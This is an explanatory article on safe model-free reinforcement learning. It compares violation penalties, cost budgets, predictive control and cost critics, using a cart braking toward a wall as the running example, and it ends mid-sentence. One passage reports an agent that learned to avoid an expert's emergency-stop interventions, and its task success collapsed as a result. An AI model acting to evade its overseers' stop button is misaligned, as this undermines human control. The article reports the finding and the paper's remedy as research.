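# Penalties versus hard constraints in model-free reinforcement learning

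## What are the agent, the reward and the constraint?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on a system, receives a number called the reward after each action, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring in more reward. Most physical tasks also have a constraint, which is something the agent must not do. A drone, for example, should fly fast and far without breaking itself. Designers usually express the constraint in one of two ways. They subtract a large amount from the reward whenever the agent does the forbidden thing (a violation penalty), or they place a component between the agent and the machine that blocks the forbidden action before it happens (commonly a safety filter). Whether the two methods are equivalent depends on how the agent learns and on exactly what the constraint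 rules out.

### The decision process

A cart stands at rest on a straight track, 17 metres from a wall. It should reach a mark 2 metres short of the wall as soon as possible. In each one-second step, the agent picks one of three actions: accelerate, which raises the speed by 1 metre per second; coast, which keeps the speed the same; or brake, which lowers it by 1 metre per second. The cart then travels at the resulting speed for that second. It cannot reverse.

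This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a). The cart's state is the pair (x, v), its distance from the wall and its speed. Nothing on this track is random, so braking in state (7, 4) always leads to state (4, 3). The reward is 1 on the step when the cart reaches or passes the mark and 0 on every other step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include speed, because distance alone does not determine where the cart will be a second later.

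A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and it may involve chance. The return is the sum of rewards along a run, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends, and it favours policies that collect their reward sooner (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). One can also read it as an assumption that the run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. The value function V(s) is the expected return from following a policy from state s onwards.

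Suppose one policy accelerates the cart in every step, so its speeds are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres per second and it reaches the mark in the fifth second. With γ = 0.99, the return is 0.99⁴, or 0.961. At the mark, the cart is moving at 5 metres per second with 2 metres of track left, so it hits the wall one second later whatever the agent does. Under a second policy, the cart's speeds are 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2. It reaches the mark in the sixth second and stops a metre from the wall, for a return of 0.99⁵, or 0.951. Only full acceleration covers the 15 metres in five seconds, so the policy that crashes has a higher return than any safe policy.

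### Learning from samples

If the agent knew the transition and reward functions, it could compute the best policy for a problem this small without moving the cart. Reinforcement learning is for the case where it does not know them, so it has to act. Each step gives it one sampled transition, consisting of the state it was in, the action it took, the reward, and the next state.

Q-learning turns such samples into a table of values. The entry Q(s, a) is an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each transition the agent moves one entry a little way towards what it has just observed:

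Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is a small step size, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. In this example, every entry in the table starts at zero and η = 0.1. The first time the cart brakes in state (4, 3), it reaches the mark and earns 1, so the entry for braking there rises to 0.1. The next time it brakes in state (7, 4), it earns nothing but lands in (4, 3), where the best entry is now 0.1, so the entry for braking in (7, 4) rises to 0.0099. Repeated updates spread the reward's effect to earlier states, one transition at a time. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally takes a random one, since it can't learn about actions it never tries. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead.

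Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a formula with adjustable parameters θ, often the weights of a neural network, whose output is a probability for each action. The agent completes some runs, computes their returns, and changes θ so as to make the actions from the better runs more probable. The direction of the change is an average, over sampled runs, of

Σ (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

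where the sum covers the steps of a run and b is a baseline, a reference level that separates good returns from bad ones. Suppose the cart's policy has so far accelerated or braked with equal probability in state (7, 4), and the agent samples one run of each kind. The returns are 0.961 and 0.951, the baseline is their mean, and the update makes accelerating more probable. These estimates are noisy, as Murphy points out, and learning can be slow for that reason. A common remedy is to learn a value function alongside the policy and use it as the baseline; this learned estimate is the critic, and the combination goes by the name of actor-critic.

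Both methods are model-free, meaning that they work without the transition function. After training, a Q-table may hold the value 0.99 for braking in state (7, 4), but it doesn't record that braking there leads to (4, 3). A model-based method would first learn such transitions and then plan with them. Skipping this step helps when the system is complicated, but model-free methods typically need many more trials. Many of those trials take place in a simulator, which contains a model of the system, but the learner still sees only the samples the simulator produces.

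### Four kinds of requirement

Engineers write "do not hit the wall" as at least four different safety requirements for a learning system, and what a penalty can achieve depends a good deal on which one they use.

The simplest constraint is a limit on actions. A robot's motors tolerate only so much torque, so the controller may never command more than a fixed maximum. Software can check each command before the motors act on it and reduce any that exceeds the maximum. Liu, Halev and Liu (2021), in *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, call this an explicit constraint, meaning that it has a formula one can evaluate for any proposed action.

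A state constraint forbids certain states at every step. For the cart, it requires x > 0. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. One lapse is enough to ruin the task permanently, even if the robot's average over earlier runs was excellent. A state constraint applies to the outcome of an action, and in the scheme of Liu, Halev and Liu it is usually implicit, meaning that no known formula links the action to the outcome, so the link has to be modeled or learned from data.

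When outcomes are partly random, a designer may settle for limiting the probability of a violation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the system to stay in its safe set for the whole of a run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerated risk. A spacecraft landing is a typical case. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, state the probability for each time step separately, which is a weaker requirement. A system that satisfies its constraint with 99 per cent probability at each of 100 independent steps satisfies it at all of them only about 37 per cent of the time.

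The last kind is a limit on expected total cost, and most research on safe reinforcement learning uses it. Besides the reward, each step now produces a cost c(s, a): energy used, say, or 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Write J_r(π) for the expected return of a policy and J_c(π) for its expected total cost, discounted in the same way. The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

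where d is a budget that the designer sets. This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the standard reference for it is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Altman's concern was wider than safety. The publisher, Routledge, describes the setting as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

Altman proved that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose actions at random, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. For the cart, let hitting the wall cost 1, leave the cost undiscounted, and set d = 0.1. The fast and safe policies diverge in state (7, 4), where the fast one accelerates and the safe one brakes. The optimal policy accelerates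 there with probability 0.1 and brakes with probability 0.9. Its expected return is 0.952, slightly better than the safe policy's, and it drives into the wall in one run out of ten. The optimisation has worked correctly, because a budget of 0.1 permits that crash rate.

In this example the expected cost equals the probability of a crash, because a run can contain only one crash. With discounting the two would no longer be equal, since a crash a hundred steps into a run would count for little more than a third of an immediate one. They can also differ widely when violations can repeat. Suppose the cart runs on a longer track with a speed limit, and each second above the limit has a cost of 1. One policy breaks the limit for one second in every run, and another breaks it for 100 seconds in one run out of a hundred. Both have an expected cost of 1, but the probability of a violation is 100 per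 cent under the first policy and 1 per cent under the second. Mestres and colleagues stress that the two formulations are not equivalent, although a suitable cost limit can imply a probability limit. For instance, if the expected number of violations is at most δ, the probability of having any is also at most δ.

A limit on expected cost becomes a state constraint again only when the budget is zero. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) define a controller's discounted risk as, in effect, the discounted count of its visits to forbidden states. They prove that, in systems without randomness, the controller is safe exactly when this risk is zero.

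Brunke and colleagues classify requirements by the strength of the guarantee. A hard constraint holds at every step. A soft constraint discourages violations but allows them, either with a penalty in the objective or within a budget, and they place the expected-cost limit of the CMDP in this category. Kushwaha and colleagues instead describe the CMDP as treating costs as hard constraints, which is right in the sense that a policy whose expected cost exceeds d is inadmissible. But the limit applies to the policy's average cost, so any single run can still end in a crash. The stricter usage is therefore more helpful for a machine that would not survive one.

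### Clear of the wall and already lost

The failure set is the set of states that a state constraint forbids. For the cart, it contains every state with x ≤ 0, where the cart has touched the wall or would have gone through it. Checking before each action that the next state lies outside this set is not enough to ensure safety.

Suppose the cart hasn't touched anything yet, but is 6 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 4 metres per second. The agent brakes, the speed falls to 3, and 3 metres remain. It brakes again, the speed falls to 2, and 1 metre remains. It brakes a third time, and the cart hits the wall at 1 metre per second. Coasting or accelerating would have made the cart crash sooner. From 7 metres, the same braking would have stopped it 1 metre from the wall.

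The shortest stopping distance for a cart at speed v is (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 metres.

| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Smallest distance from which the cart can still stop in time (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 |

The states with x > v(v − 1)/2 form the cart's viability kernel, which Massiani and colleagues define as the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure for all time. A system can stay inside its kernel indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within finite time. The requirement "never enter the failure set" is therefore equivalent to "never leave the viability kernel". A controller can act on the second version because it identifies the last moment when braking can still prevent failure.

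Membership of the kernel guarantees only that the agent can survive. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim et al., 2019) uses a toy spaceship with numbered states. States 1, 2 and 3 make up the kernel, state 5 is the crash, and state 4 corresponds to the cart at 6 metres. State 3 is viable, but the ship can never get from there to state 1 or 2. A cart that has stopped 10 metres past the start of its track is in a similar position, since it cannot reverse. A cart that stands still for ever is also viable, though it does nothing useful.

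Randomness makes the kernel harder to define. Suppose the track is wet, and in one second out of a hundred the brakes slip and the speed stays the same. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines the kernel for random systems as the states from which the system can avoid failure with probability 1. On the wet track, only a stationary cart qualifies, because a moving cart has some chance, however small, of slipping all the way to the wall. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weaker definition, which requires that some policy keep the system out of failure with probability at least 1 − δ over a finite number of steps. From state (7, 4), the brakes must work four times in a row, which has a probability of about 96 per cent. The state is therefore inside the kernel for δ = 0.05 but outside it for δ = 0.01.

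Drawing up the table required knowing how far the cart rolls while it brakes, which is a fact about the transition function, not the failure set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) therefore asks the engineer to specify only the violations. Nobody could list the "irrecoverable" states, the ones that lead to a violation whatever the agent does next, without knowing the system's dynamics. The paper instead assumes that a violation follows an irrecoverable state within some fixed number of steps. For a cart moving at no more than 4 metres per second, that number is three.

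## Why can model-free learning not enforce a state constraint by itself?

Keeping the cart inside its viability kernel requires knowing where each action leads. Some controllers use a model of the system to predict this before they act. A model-free agent has no such model, and the values it learns only partly substitute for one.

### Nine plans or three numbers

Model predictive control (MPC) is a standard engineering method that chooses each action by simulating the near future. At every step, the controller measures the current state s and searches for the sequence of N actions that solves

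maximise Σ r(ŝₖ, aₖ) + V(ŝ_N)

subject to ŝ₀ = s, ŝₖ₊₁ = f(ŝₖ, aₖ) and h(ŝₖ, aₖ) ≥ 0

The hats mark predicted states. The function f is the model, V estimates the reward to come after the last predicted step, and h is negative in forbidden states. The controller carries out only the first action, measures the state again, and solves a new problem. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same problem with costs in place of rewards. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) highlights two differences from reinforcement learning. The problem includes constraint functions like h, and the model usually leaves out randomness.

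Suppose the cart is in state (7, 4), meaning it is 7 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second. The controller plans two seconds ahead and can choose one of three actions each second, so there are nine possible plans. The table gives the predicted distance from the wall in metres.

| First action | After 1 second | After 2 seconds, if it then brakes | If it then coasts | If it then accelerates |
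|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coast | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Accelerate | 2 | −2 | −3 | −4 |

Seven of the nine plans touch or pass through the wall, and the controller rejects them regardless of their reward. The other two both begin with braking, so the cart brakes on its first run, without ever having hit a wall.

After training on the reward alone, a Q-learning agent in the same state has a value of 1 for accelerating, which reaches the mark at once, and 0.99 for both coasting and braking, which reach it a second later. The agent accelerates and crashes. Coasting and braking have the same value, even though the cart can still stop after braking but not after coasting. The rule x > 0 can't be applied to the agent's table, because the table links each action to a return and not to a next state. A penalty for hitting the wall would lower the values of accelerating and coasting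 once the agent had hit it often enough, but the agent would still choose the action with the highest value without testing the constraint.

In a table comparing the two approaches, Reiter and colleagues rate constraint handling as "inherent" in MPC and "hard to achieve" in reinforcement learning. They add that the comparison is simplified and has exceptions.

### Action limits and state limits

Limits on actions are much easier, because software can restrict a command before it reaches the motors. The simplest way is to clip it at the maximum. Another is to squash it. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains controllers for an underwater vehicle that follows pipelines, draws a raw number from a normal distribution and passes it through the hyperbolic tangent:

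z ~ N(μ(s), σ), a = tanh(z)

The result always lies between −1 and 1. If a motor tolerates 20 newton-metres and the software multiplies a by 20, a raw output of 0.5 becomes a command of 9.2 and a raw output of 3 becomes 19.9. No raw output can produce more than 20. The paper recommends squashing over clipping because clipping sets the policy gradient to zero for every sample beyond the limit, whereas squashing keeps it above zero. For several actions that share a resource and must add up to one, *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* describes a final softmax layer, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. These limits hold from the first step of training, when the network's weights are still random.

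To enforce a state limit in the same way, the software would need to know which actions are safe in the current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) defines an action as safe if, after it, some policy can satisfy the constraint at every later time. For the cart, this set has a formula. If an action results in speed u, the cart travels u metres during that second and then needs another u(u − 1)/2 metres to stop. The action is therefore safe when

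x > u(u + 1)/2

In state (7, 4), braking gives u = 3 and requires more than 6 metres. Coasting requires more than 10 and accelerating more than 15, so only braking is safe. The formula turns the state limit into an action limit that varies by state and that software could enforce as easily as a torque limit. Model-based filters work this way. But the formula is a small model too, since it assumes that the cart travels at its new speed for exactly one second and that each second of braking slows it by exactly 1 metre per second.

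Most machines have no such formula. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests several algorithms that replace a forbidden action with an allowed one. Its tasks with state constraints had no available formula for the allowed actions. None of the algorithms violated the constraint in the easiest of these tasks, but violations remained in harder ones even after the algorithms replaced actions.

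### Averages, random actions and unfamiliar states

A penalty and extensive training help make up for the missing model, but several features of model-free learning still allow constraint violations.

The first is that the agent maximises an average over runs. Suppose a crash subtracts 5 from the return, and a shortcut adds 0.1 to the return of every run but causes a crash in one run out of a hundred. Crashes then reduce the average return by only 0.05, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. Rarer crashes are also hard to detect. If the shortcut causes a crash once in a thousand runs, a batch of 100 runs contains no crash about 90 per cent of the time, and the update from such a batch makes the shortcut more probable. Reiter and colleagues note that rare but large negative rewards make value estimates particularly difficult to learn.

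Setting the cost budget of a CMDP close to zero doesn't reliably enforce a state constraint. Zhang et al. report in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* that an agent with such a budget often either fails to improve or still ends up with a cost above zero. A run may contain thousands of steps, and its total cost gives little indication of which actions caused it.

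Exploration causes violations even when the learned policy is safe. Suppose the agent has learned to brake in state (7, 4), but takes a random action 10 per cent of the time. One in three random actions is braking, so the cart brakes with a probability of about 93 per cent. It must brake four times in a row, because coasting even once on the way to a stop leads to the wall. It manages this in only 76 per cent of runs and crashes in the other 24 per cent. The designer can switch off the random actions after training, but the agent needs them while it is learning.

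Even then, the policy is reliable only in states like those covered in training. Starting 17 metres from the wall, the cart can't exceed 5 metres per second before hitting it. If someone later moves the start back to 40 metres, the cart can reach higher speeds, for which a Q-table has no learned values. A neural network would still output a value, but with no guarantee that it is right. Reiter and colleagues write that learned policies generalise beyond their training data to some extent, but with hardly any predictable behaviour or guarantees. Engineers therefore try to make the training data cover every state the system will encounter in use. The stopping formula, by contrast, works just as well at 8 metres per second as at 4, provided the brakes work equally well at both speeds.

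More generally, training alone may never be enough. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that no policy can be certified as safe without some assumption about the unknown dynamics. Any finite set of transitions is compatible with many systems, and an action that is harmless in one of them may be fatal in another. The paper's algorithm, which learns a model, keeps the expected cost within its budget throughout training by assuming a prior model with a known bound on its error and at least one policy that is safe for every system within that bound.

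### What predictive control has to assume

Predictive control also needs assumptions, including one about what happens after the last predicted step. Suppose the cart is in state (10, 3) and the controller again plans two seconds ahead. If the cart accelerates twice, it passes the mark in the second second and is still 1 metre from the wall. This plan breaks no constraint, and only plans that begin with accelerating reach the mark so soon, so the controller accelerates. That puts the cart in state (6, 4), outside the viability kernel. A second later it has braked to (3, 3), where all nine of the controller's plans hit the wall.

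The usual remedy is a terminal condition, which requires each plan to end in a specified set of states. This set should be control-invariant, meaning that a suitable controller can always keep the system inside it. The cart's viability kernel is such a set. From (10, 3), every plan that starts by accelerating ends outside the kernel, so the controller rejects all of those plans and coasts.

With a terminal condition, if an acceptable plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains the standard proof. Suppose the controller carries out a₀, the first action of a plan a₀, a₁, …, a_{N−1} that ends in the terminal set. At the next step, it can reuse a₁, …, a_{N−1} and add an action that keeps the system inside the set, which for the cart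 is braking. The controller may find a better plan, but this one is always available.

The ideal terminal set is the largest safe set, which is often hard to compute. A simpler choice, also safe, is to require every plan to end with the cart at a standstill. But with a two-second plan the cart could never exceed 1 metre per second, because stopping from 2 metres per second would take both seconds and leave no time in the plan for speeding up.

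The proof also assumes that the model matches the real system. Suppose the brakes have worn and slow the cart by only 0.5 metres per second each second. In state (7, 4), the controller brakes and expects the cart to reach (4, 3), but it reaches (3.5, 3.5) instead. The controller then has no acceptable plan, because the cart would hit the wall within two seconds even with the working brakes in the model. With the actual brakes, a crash was already unavoidable at (7, 4), since stopping from 4 metres per second takes 14 metres.

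A controller with no acceptable plan has no action to send to the machine. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains that disturbances, model errors and state-estimation errors make this likely in practice. Engineers therefore often soften the constraint with a slack variable ξ, which measures how far a plan may exceed the limit. They replace h ≥ 0 with h ≥ −ξ, where ξ ≥ 0, and subtract ρξ from the objective. The worn-out cart would then at least keep braking, because other plans would take it further into the wall and incur a larger penalty.

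Predictive control often uses penalties too. A penalty with a suitable form and a large enough weight need not weaken the constraint when it can be met. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) proves, for its own controller, that a linear penalty is exact once its weight passes a finite threshold, meaning that the slack is zero whenever the original problem has a solution. But this result concerns the optimisation problem, and a plan with zero predicted violation can still violate the constraint on a real machine.

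*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control* (Li and Lee, 2026) shows how close the two approaches can get. Its controller runs a simulated chemical reactor under random disturbances. The controller plans with a nominal model, which assumes no further disturbances, and uses a learned critic to estimate the costs beyond the end of the plan. The critic is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Adding the critic reduced the squared tracking error by an average of 81 per cent over five random seeds. In these experiments, the limits within the planning horizon were hard constraints, and the reactor stayed well inside them.

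In an appendix, Li and Lee soften one of the limits, a maximum product concentration of 2.4 moles per litre. The best value of the slack is exactly the predicted overshoot, so the slack variable is equivalent to adding

ρ · max(0, concentration − 2.4)

to the cost of each step. A designer of a model-free agent might subtract the same term from its reward. Li and Lee state that these soft constraints and penalties, because they apply to nominal predictions, do not guarantee that the disturbed reactor respects the limit. If the model predicts 2.35 and a disturbance adds 0.1, for instance, the predicted penalty is zero and the real concentration is too high. Nor does the learned critic enforce a terminal set, which would have to be a separate constraint.

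The two still differ in timing. A predictive controller calculates the slack before it acts, so a positive value indicates a predicted violation that may still be some seconds away, whereas a model-free agent receives its penalty after the violation has happened.

### Can a cost critic do the checking?

A model-free agent can also learn to anticipate violations. Alongside the critic for reward, it can train a second one for cost. The cost critic estimates

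Q_c(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

which is the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this pair of critics as the usual arrangement in safe actor-critic methods. Zhang and colleagues use it to replace the state constraint with a condition that the agent can evaluate before acting, Q_c(s, a) ≤ δ. In their experiments, each violation costs 1 and δ is 0.1. With γ = 0.99, a certain violation 100 steps ahead still contributes 0.37 to Q_c, so the condition would rule out the action that leads to it.

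A perfect cost critic would work well for the cart. Suppose hitting the wall has a cost of 1 and the policy brakes after the first action. In state (7, 4), Q_c is 0.99 for accelerating or coasting and 0 for braking. A threshold of 0.1 allows only braking, as the predictive controller did, and the agent can apply it without a model.

Even these exact values depend on the policy. If the policy accelerates after the first action, the cart hits the wall during the next second whichever action came first. Q_c is then 0.99 for all three actions, which doesn't show that braking could save the cart. The critic measures only whether the current policy fails, but a state belongs to the viability kernel if any policy can avoid failure from there. Q_c is also an average, so an action with a 10 per cent chance of an immediate crash can satisfy the condition Q_c ≤ 0.1.

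One can train the critic to estimate the cost of taking the least costly action at each later step, instead of the current policy's action. This brings the critic closer to the kernel, but noisy estimates then tend to make states look safer than they are. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The lower of the two estimates, which the critic learns from, is 0.4 in three cases out of four and 0.6 in the fourth, so it averages 0.45.

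Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that a similar bias arises in actor-critic methods, where the policy moves towards actions with a low estimated cost. They tested two established algorithms for CMDPs: constrained policy optimisation, which restricts how far each update may change the policy, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty weight during training. They compared each critic's cost estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 runs of the current policy, and found that the estimates were consistently too low across the test environments. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because the agent will tend to choose actions with a high reward and an underestimated cost.

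One remedy raises the estimated cost of states that resemble unsafe ones the agent has already visited, and it reduced violations significantly. Another option is to train several critics and use the highest estimate. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this so that a single low estimate can't make an action look safe, and describes the technique as a heuristic. Using the highest estimate helps most when the critics disagree. If none of them has data on a danger, they may all underestimate it.

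Some methods resemble a hard constraint because they use the cost critic to reject or correct actions before they reach the machine, but Zhao and colleagues point out that an imperfect critic undermines their safety guarantee. One such method, by Zhang and colleagues, would have a formal guarantee only if its critic were perfect, which is hard to prove.

A predictive controller's check can be wrong too, since it relies on a model. But an engineer can safely test much of that model. Braking for one second far from the wall would show that the worn brakes reduce the cart's speed by 0.5 metres per second instead of 1. It is harder to test a cost critic's estimate that braking in state (7, 4) is safe, because the direct test is to brake there and see whether the cart crashes.

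## What forms does a violation penalty take?

Engineers used penalties in ordinary optimisation long before anyone applied them to reinforcement learning. They replaced the constraint with a term in the objective that penalises violations, so they could use any algorithm for unconstrained problems. In reinforcement learning, the penalty usually goes into the reward. A designer can apply the penalty to each violating step, to a whole run, or to the average over many runs, and the resulting policies can differ considerably.

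### An example with one variable

Suppose the task is to minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. Without the limit, the best value is x = 2. With it, the best value is x = 1, the closest that the limit allows. A quadratic penalty turns this into

minimise (x − 2)² + ρ · max(0, x − 1)²

where the weight ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at x = 1 + 1/(1 + ρ), which is above 1 for every finite ρ. A linear penalty, ρ · max(0, x − 1), puts the minimum at x = 2 − ρ/2 as long as ρ is below 2, and at exactly x = 1 from then on.

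| Weight ρ | Best x with the quadratic penalty | Best x with the linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 1 |

The two penalties differ in their slope at the limit. At x = 1, a small increase in x improves the original objective at a rate of 2. The quadratic penalty has zero slope there, so a small enough violation always improves the original objective by more than the penalty it adds. The linear penalty has slope ρ as soon as x exceeds 1, so once ρ reaches 2, no violation improves the penalized objective. The penalty is then exact, in the same sense as the linear slack penalty in predictive control.

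Quadratic penalties remain popular because they are differentiable at the limit, which suits gradient-based algorithms. The usual way to reduce the remaining violation is to solve the problem repeatedly, raising the penalty weight ρ about tenfold each time and starting from the previous solution. Very large weights make the problem hard to solve numerically.

### Charging for each violating step

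The simplest penalty in reinforcement learning replaces the reward r with

r − βc

where c is 1 on a violating step and 0 otherwise, and β is a fixed weight. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this form under the name PPOCost, after PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

A fixed penalty is the same for every violation, whatever its size, so it can deter small violations but not large ones. Suppose the cart runs on a long track, receives a reward of 0.1 for every metre it travels, and loses 0.15 for each second it spends above a speed limit of 3 metres per second. At the limit, it receives 0.30 per second. At 4 metres per second it receives 0.40 and loses 0.15, which leaves 0.25, less than it gets at the limit. At 5 metres per second it is left with 0.35, which is more than it gets by obeying the limit.

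A penalty that grows with the violation avoids this. If the penalty is 0.15 for each metre per second above the limit, the cart's net reward is 0.25 at 4 metres per second and 0.20 at 5, and the best speed is 3. A quadratic penalty of 0.15 times the square of the excess also makes 4 and 5 worse than 3. But if the cart could choose any speed, the best one under the quadratic penalty would be 3.33, for the same reason that the quadratic penalty overshot in the example with one variable.

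Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, use a quadratic charge to train a controller for a simulated bioreactor. From the return of each run they subtract

μ Σ max(g, 0)²

where g is the amount by which a state exceeds a limit, and the sum covers all limits and time steps. Because the process is partly random, they also tighten each limit by a margin called a back-off. They simulate many runs, count how many stay within all the original limits, and adjust the margins until they can be confident that the probability of a run without violations reaches the required level. A margin can also offset the overshoot of a quadratic penalty. If the cart's charge began at 2.67 metres per second instead of 3, its best speed would be 3.

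### Ending the run

A crash usually ends the run, so designers often penalize it once. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot to get out of narrow dead ends. The robot gains 500 for reaching the exit and loses 100 for a minor collision and 500 for a crash, all much larger than the rewards it gets for moving.

The penalty can also depend on how bad the crash is. In *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* (2026), the agent loses between 15 and 51 points for a crash, depending on the rocket's speed, tilt and distance from the target. When a crash is already certain, a penalty that rises with impact speed gives the agent a reason to brake, which a flat penalty does not. In state (6, 4), for example, the cart can still slow to 1 metre per second before it hits the wall. Penalties for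 different violations also have to be consistent with one another. In the rocket task, the agent loses 30 points for leaving the permitted airspace, so a rocket heading for the worst kind of crash would lose fewer points by flying out of the airspace.

Ending the run affects the return even if the designer charges nothing. *ReBound* (2026), which trains a driving agent, gives the Q-learning target for tasks in which a collision ends the run:

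r + γ(1 − c) max Q(s′, a′)

Here c is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. After a collision only r is left, so later rewards count as zero. Whether this is a loss depends on the sign of those rewards. With γ = 0.99, an agent that crashes loses up to 99 in discounted future reward if every step gives 1, but gains up to 99 compared with continuing if every step gives −1.

The second case arises easily, because designers often subtract reward at each step to encourage speed. Suppose a drone loses 1 point per second until it reaches a destination 60 seconds away, and it can crash after 2 seconds. Ignoring discounting, the full flight has a return of −60 and the crash a return of −2. If the crash penalty is less than 58, crashing is still the better choice. If the drone instead earned 1 point for every second in the air, it would lose out on 58 points by crashing early, even without an explicit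 penalty.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, describe both effects in imitation learning, where an agent earns reward for behaving like an expert. One common reward formula is always positive, which encourages agents to move in loops and collect more reward instead of finishing the task, while another is always negative and encourages them to end the run early. Either formula can produce good results on a task that suits its bias, even without expert data. To correct this, they treat the end of a run as a state and have the algorithm learn its reward. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for the bias with two tasks of three states each, one in which every reward is +1 and one in which every reward is −1. An algorithm biased towards long or short runs passes one test and fails the other.

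Some methods penalize a violation only by ending the run. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) replaces the constraint with a rule that ends the run on a violation, and presents the new problem as having the same optimal policy as the constrained one. This requires the agent to lose more reward from the run ending than it gains from the violation. The cart on its original 17-metre track loses no reward when the run ends, because it collects its only reward at the mark, a second before it hits the wall.

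Termination can also outweigh the rest of the reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert supervises an agent and can press an emergency stop. When the learning update treated the stop as a termination, the agent learned to avoid interventions even though the reward for doing so was zero, and its task success rate collapsed. The paper instead treats the stop as a truncation, so the run ends but the update still includes the estimated value of the next state.

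A softer version multiplies each reward by 1 − δ, where δ acts as a probability of termination that depends on the violation. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out a flaw in combining this with other penalties, such as one for high power use. Suppose a step receives 1 for progress and −3 for power, a total of −2. A violation with δ = 0.5 halves this to −1, so the robot gains by violating the constraint. The paper therefore makes every reward term non-negative and rewards low power use instead of penalizing high power use.

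### Charging before anything has happened

The agent receives a collision penalty only after it collides, so some designers instead penalize it for getting close to the boundary. The two common measures of closeness are distance and time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if both kept their current velocity.

Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, derive the charge from a control barrier function, a tool that engineers more often use to block unsafe actions. A barrier function h is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The associated condition limits how fast h may fall, and allows a slower fall as h gets smaller. In simplified form, it requires

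ψ = h(s′) − h(s) + αh(s) ≥ 0

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. If the action breaks the condition, the agent receives a penalty of

−min(1, −ψ/ψ₀)

which grows in proportion to the breach until it reaches −1. The threshold ψ₀ sets the scale.

For the cart, let h be the distance from the wall and α = 0.5, so the cart may use at most half its remaining distance in one second. In state (7, 4), braking uses 3 of the 7 metres and incurs no penalty. Coasting uses 4 and accelerating uses 5, so ψ is −0.5 and −1.5, and with ψ₀ = 2 the penalties are −0.25 and −0.75. The agent learns at once that braking is the better action, although none of the three actions would make the cart hit the wall within that second. But the result depends on the choice of h. In state (10, 3), accelerating uses only 4 of the 10 metres and incurs no penalty, yet it takes the cart to (6, 4), from which it can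 no longer stop.

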